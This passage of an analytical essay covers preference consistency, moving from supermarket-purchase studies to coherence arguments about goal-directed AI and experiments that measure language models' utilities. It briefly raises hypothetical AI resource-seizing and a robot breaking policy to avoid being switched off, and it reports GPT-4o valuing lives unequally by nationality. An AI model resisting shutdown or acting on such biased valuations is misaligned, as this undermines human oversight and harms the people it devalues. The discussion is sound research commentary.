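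| Houtman–Maks index | The largest share of the purchases that is consistent | 50% |
| Money pump index | How much of her spending a trader could extract | 20% |
| Minimum cost index | The cheapest set of comparisons to ignore, as a share of spending | 10% |

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested people's consistency in a large experiment in the Netherlands. Scores varied markedly, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, so it was natural to treat the scores as a measure of how well people make decisions.

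Chen and colleagues checked whether the scores carry over from one setting to another. They started with 6,144 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 months, 1,055 of whom also took part in an experiment. Each participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times, with different exchange rates into cash, knowing that only one account would pay out, with equal odds for each. The customers' scores in the supermarket and in the experiment were uncorrelated on all four measures.

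People who decide well in one setting may not do so in another. Chen and colleagues favour something like this, and suggest that consistency is made up of several skills. They also found moderate correlations between three experimental tasks done by another 302 customers.

But low consistency scores in the supermarket data may also be partly due to how outcomes are defined. The data treat all the meat someone buys in a month as one good with an average price. A customer who buys stewing beef in winter and chicken in summer could therefore fail the test without changing her mind about either. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. A low score there may show only that "meat" was too coarse a description. The experiment mostly avoids this problem because a token is much the same in every round.

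### Agents that maximise their own histories

Researchers in AI safety have had a similar dispute about future AI systems. Many relied on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A very capable system would presumably notice and correct such mistakes, so we should expect it to maximise expected utility. That could be dangerous if its goals differed even slightly from ours.

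Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion is too weak to worry about. Suppose we know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history. We can then define a utility function, much like the one in the tagging proof, where U(h, a) is 1 if the policy prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step, so even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, although it has no goal that might lead it to seize resources.

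The construction needs a small correction if an agent's actions affect how long it runs. If the robot could avoid being switched off by breaking its policy once, it would lose 1 unit but might gain many more later. We can prevent this by assigning a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the robot follows the policy throughout, and 0 to every other history.

Shah also explained why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude such functions. Most of its axioms are about gambles. If we see only which history an agent produces in a world without chance, the axioms just require its preferences among histories to be transitive, and we can meet that requirement by ranking the actual history first. Shah thought people might well build AI systems that pursue goals, and he wasn't arguing that such systems will be harmless. But he considered this a claim about people, which can't be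 derived from the theorem.

One reply is that a utility function matters when it is the best way to predict what a system will do. We could predict the twitching robot with a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. Adding a model of the world and a utility function for twitching would make the program longer without improving its predictions. A strong chess program's moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it has the goal of winning than by working through its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a formal measure from his idea.

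This reply excludes Shah's function, but it makes goal-directedness depend partly on the observer. Someone who knows nothing about computers may find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants things, but that isn't evidence that the laptop is dangerous. The measure is more useful if we compare the goal-based explanation with the best alternative we could find, rather than the best one a particular person knows.

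### What is going on inside

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but points out that this doesn't make every behaviour equally likely. An agent has actual preferences and beliefs, and its behaviour may conflict with them even if the same behaviour would be coherent for an agent with different ones.

In Grace's example, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes that were the reason for the upgrade. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it really wants the owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in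 different comparisons, then it has a reason to change how it weighs them, and so does anyone who can modify it.

Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree where to go. Like Tony and Vince, who both gave nothing to the Christmas fair, the couples are doing the same thing now but will probably act differently later.

Grace also predicts that an incoherent agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes insists on fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it has made. It will then waste less and pursue its original aims more effectively.

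That seems plausible, though we don't know how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. The pressure also depends on what the agent initially wants. If an agent values red balls more on Tuesdays and has no conflicting preference, it has no reason of its own to change.

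### Caring only about the end

Shah's function gives utility to actions as they happen. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent whose utility depends only on its state at some final time. Its current state and action determine its next state. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal unless every final state has the same utility.

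Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other, or stay where it is, once a minute until noon. Its policy is always to stay. If that policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to end up as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen stays there when it could have ended in the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, since the robot would stay in the hall if it started there. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if it doesn't matter where the robot ends up.

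We can count how much this excludes. The robot can reach its best room from anywhere on the last move, so its earlier moves don't matter. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules for the last move, since the robot needs an instruction for each room it might be in:

| What we assume about the rooms | Rules that can be optimal |
|---|---|
| They may all be equally good | 27 |
| They are not all equally good | 21 |
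| No two are equally good | 3 |

The six rules ruled out in the second row send the robot to a different room for each starting point. In the last row, the robot must go to the same room from every starting point.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Suppose that X and Y can both be reached from each of two states at the same time step, and the policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the best final value reachable from X must equal the best reachable from Y, so the final states that the policy reaches from X and Y must be equally good. If such equalities link all the final states, only uniform values fit. Otherwise the final states fall into groups with no links between them. We can rank these groups and give higher values to higher groups, and the policy is optimal for those values.

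The theorem requires the restriction to final states, but not money pumps or even a second agent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that any policy can be made optimal if we may add rewards at earlier times, because we can reward whatever the policy does heavily enough to outweigh everything that follows. They conclude that coherence is a demanding requirement for a system trying to affect things far away in time or space, and that an incoherent system must be mostly concerned with what is close to it.

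The theorem also rules out no policy if the final state contains a complete record of how the agent got there. "In the kitchen, having stayed there all morning" and "in the kitchen, having come from the hall" are then different final states. No state can be reached by two routes, so a policy's choices never conflict, and some set of unequal values fits them.

Readers of the post objected that its agent starts with values for outcomes, while coherence theorems were supposed to derive those values from preferences. This fairly describes the limits of the result, which also leaves out uncertainty. The result shows what follows if a system cares about the distant future, but we need another reason to think that it does. One possible reason is that developers often train AI systems by grading their results, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system trained this way for long tasks has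 little to gain from going round in circles, but that conclusion depends on the training as well as the theorem.

### Do the theorems mention dominated strategies?

Shah didn't dispute the first half of the coherence argument, but other critics deny that any of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is only about agents who satisfy its axioms. We need separate arguments, usually money pumps, to show that agents who violate the axioms will follow a dominated strategy, and those arguments have their own assumptions.

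The dispute is mainly about completeness. Suppose Lena can't rank a job in Oslo against a job in Rome, and still can't if the Rome job pays £1,000 less. She has an offer from Rome, swaps it for the one from Oslo, and then swaps that for the Rome job at the lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse offer than she started with.

She can avoid this without completing her preferences if she never takes an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the second swap. She never has to act against her preferences to follow it, because she doesn't prefer the worse-paid Rome job to the Oslo one.

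Defenders of completeness reply that the better Rome offer has gone by the time Lena considers the second swap. Nothing still available is better than the worse-paid job, so they see no reason for her to reject it. This assumes that options an agent no longer has shouldn't affect what she does now. Machina's mother acted against that assumption when she refused a second toss, and she didn't seem irrational. So anyone who wants to exclude incomplete preferences has to fix the outcomes as jobs and salaries and also show that Lena should ignore the past.

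### Measuring the utilities of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what AI systems prefer. They listed 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only a single letter as the answer. They repeated each question several times and in both orders.

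A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats utility as partly random. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is better by 1 on average and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

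The researchers found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would have made a quarter of the groups circular. The fitted utilities also predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back, more accurately for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the directly measured utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. The test could have failed, because the sizes of the utilities came from how reliably a model chose one outcome over another, which didn't guarantee that they would match its choices among gambles. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent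 of the time.

In one disturbing result, the researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

### The letter A

Even advanced models sometimes chose the same letter, A or B, when the two outcomes were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. They averaged the answers over both orders, so a model that always answered A counted as choosing each outcome half the time. The fitted utilities then predicted the held-back choices much better.

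Leaving out the letter, A or B, is a decision about what the outcomes are. If outcomes included the letter, a model that always picks A would fit a very simple utility function, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Leaving the letter out gives better predictions, which is a good reason to do so when studying what a model thinks about kayaks and poverty. But the better predictions don't show that the model is really indifferent between the two options, because a habit of picking the first one would produce the same answers.

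*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead estimates the bias towards one position separately from the preferences. Asking four small models to reason step by step didn't remove the bias. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, switching to the other position. An experimenter who ignored position would misjudge the preferences of these models, at least.

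Another way to allow for inconsistent answers is to assume that models make mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a single utility function to fifteen kinds of choice task, including social and environmental ones, after reducing every option to three numbers. In this theory, a model is more likely to choose options with higher utility, but sometimes chooses at random. No single choice can refute such a theory, so we have to judge it by how well it predicts many choices. Because the three numbers mean the same thing in every task, the theory could still fail, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula did in the dictator game.

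The more structure we assume in a utility function, the easier it is for a model's judgments to violate it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines language models that turn a person's description of what she wants into numbers. It tests whether one stable utility function measured in dollars can reproduce the models' average judgments, and finds that it can't. This test is stricter than checking that preferences don't form a circle. Suppose a model values one flat at $30 a month more than a second, and the second at $20 a month more than a third. To avoid a circle, it only has to prefer the first flat to the third. To fit a utility function in dollars, it has to value the first at exactly $50 a month more than the third.

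### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the measured utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

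The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models, which couldn't see the prizes, compared the two entries.

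| What the prompts compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since they did so when asked to try hard. The prizes also had some effect on their work, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful, though Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

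Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. This is right but incomplete, because utilities explain actions only together with beliefs. A model that doubted the sponsor existed, or thought extra effort wouldn't affect who won, would have no reason to work harder for a better prize. To rule this out, we would need to measure the models' beliefs about the competition as well as their preferences.

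### What a good fit shows

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 parameters to fit them, a mean and a variance for each outcome. A good fit is therefore a substantial finding. Each outcome appears in many comparisons, so a language model's choices could easily have been inconsistent, and the smaller models' choices were inconsistent more often.

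But the researchers wrote the list, and a different list might have given a different result. Many of their outcomes are so far apart in value that almost anything that has learned what people consider good and bad will rank them as expected, with $500,000 above $10 and falling poverty above an asteroid impact. A list of Christmas ornaments, each better than the next in a different respect, would be more likely to produce circular preferences. So would Maurice's three options, if a model treated cowardice as he did. The method would count this as inconsistency because it assigns staying at home only one utility.

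The wording also leaves a lot unspecified. It's unclear what receiving a kayak would mean for a language model. If GPT-4o associates a life saved in one country with more poverty than a life saved in another, the calculated exchange rate between lives may partly reflect that association. We could test this by describing the people in more detail and checking whether the rate changes.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the ranking exists before the comparison. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity while it read that outcome alone. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The scores in Shah's construction just record the choice, but a score that can be read before the alternative appears does more than that. However, the same activity could represent how good most people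 would consider the outcome, and the probes alone can't show whether it represents this or what the model would act to bring about.
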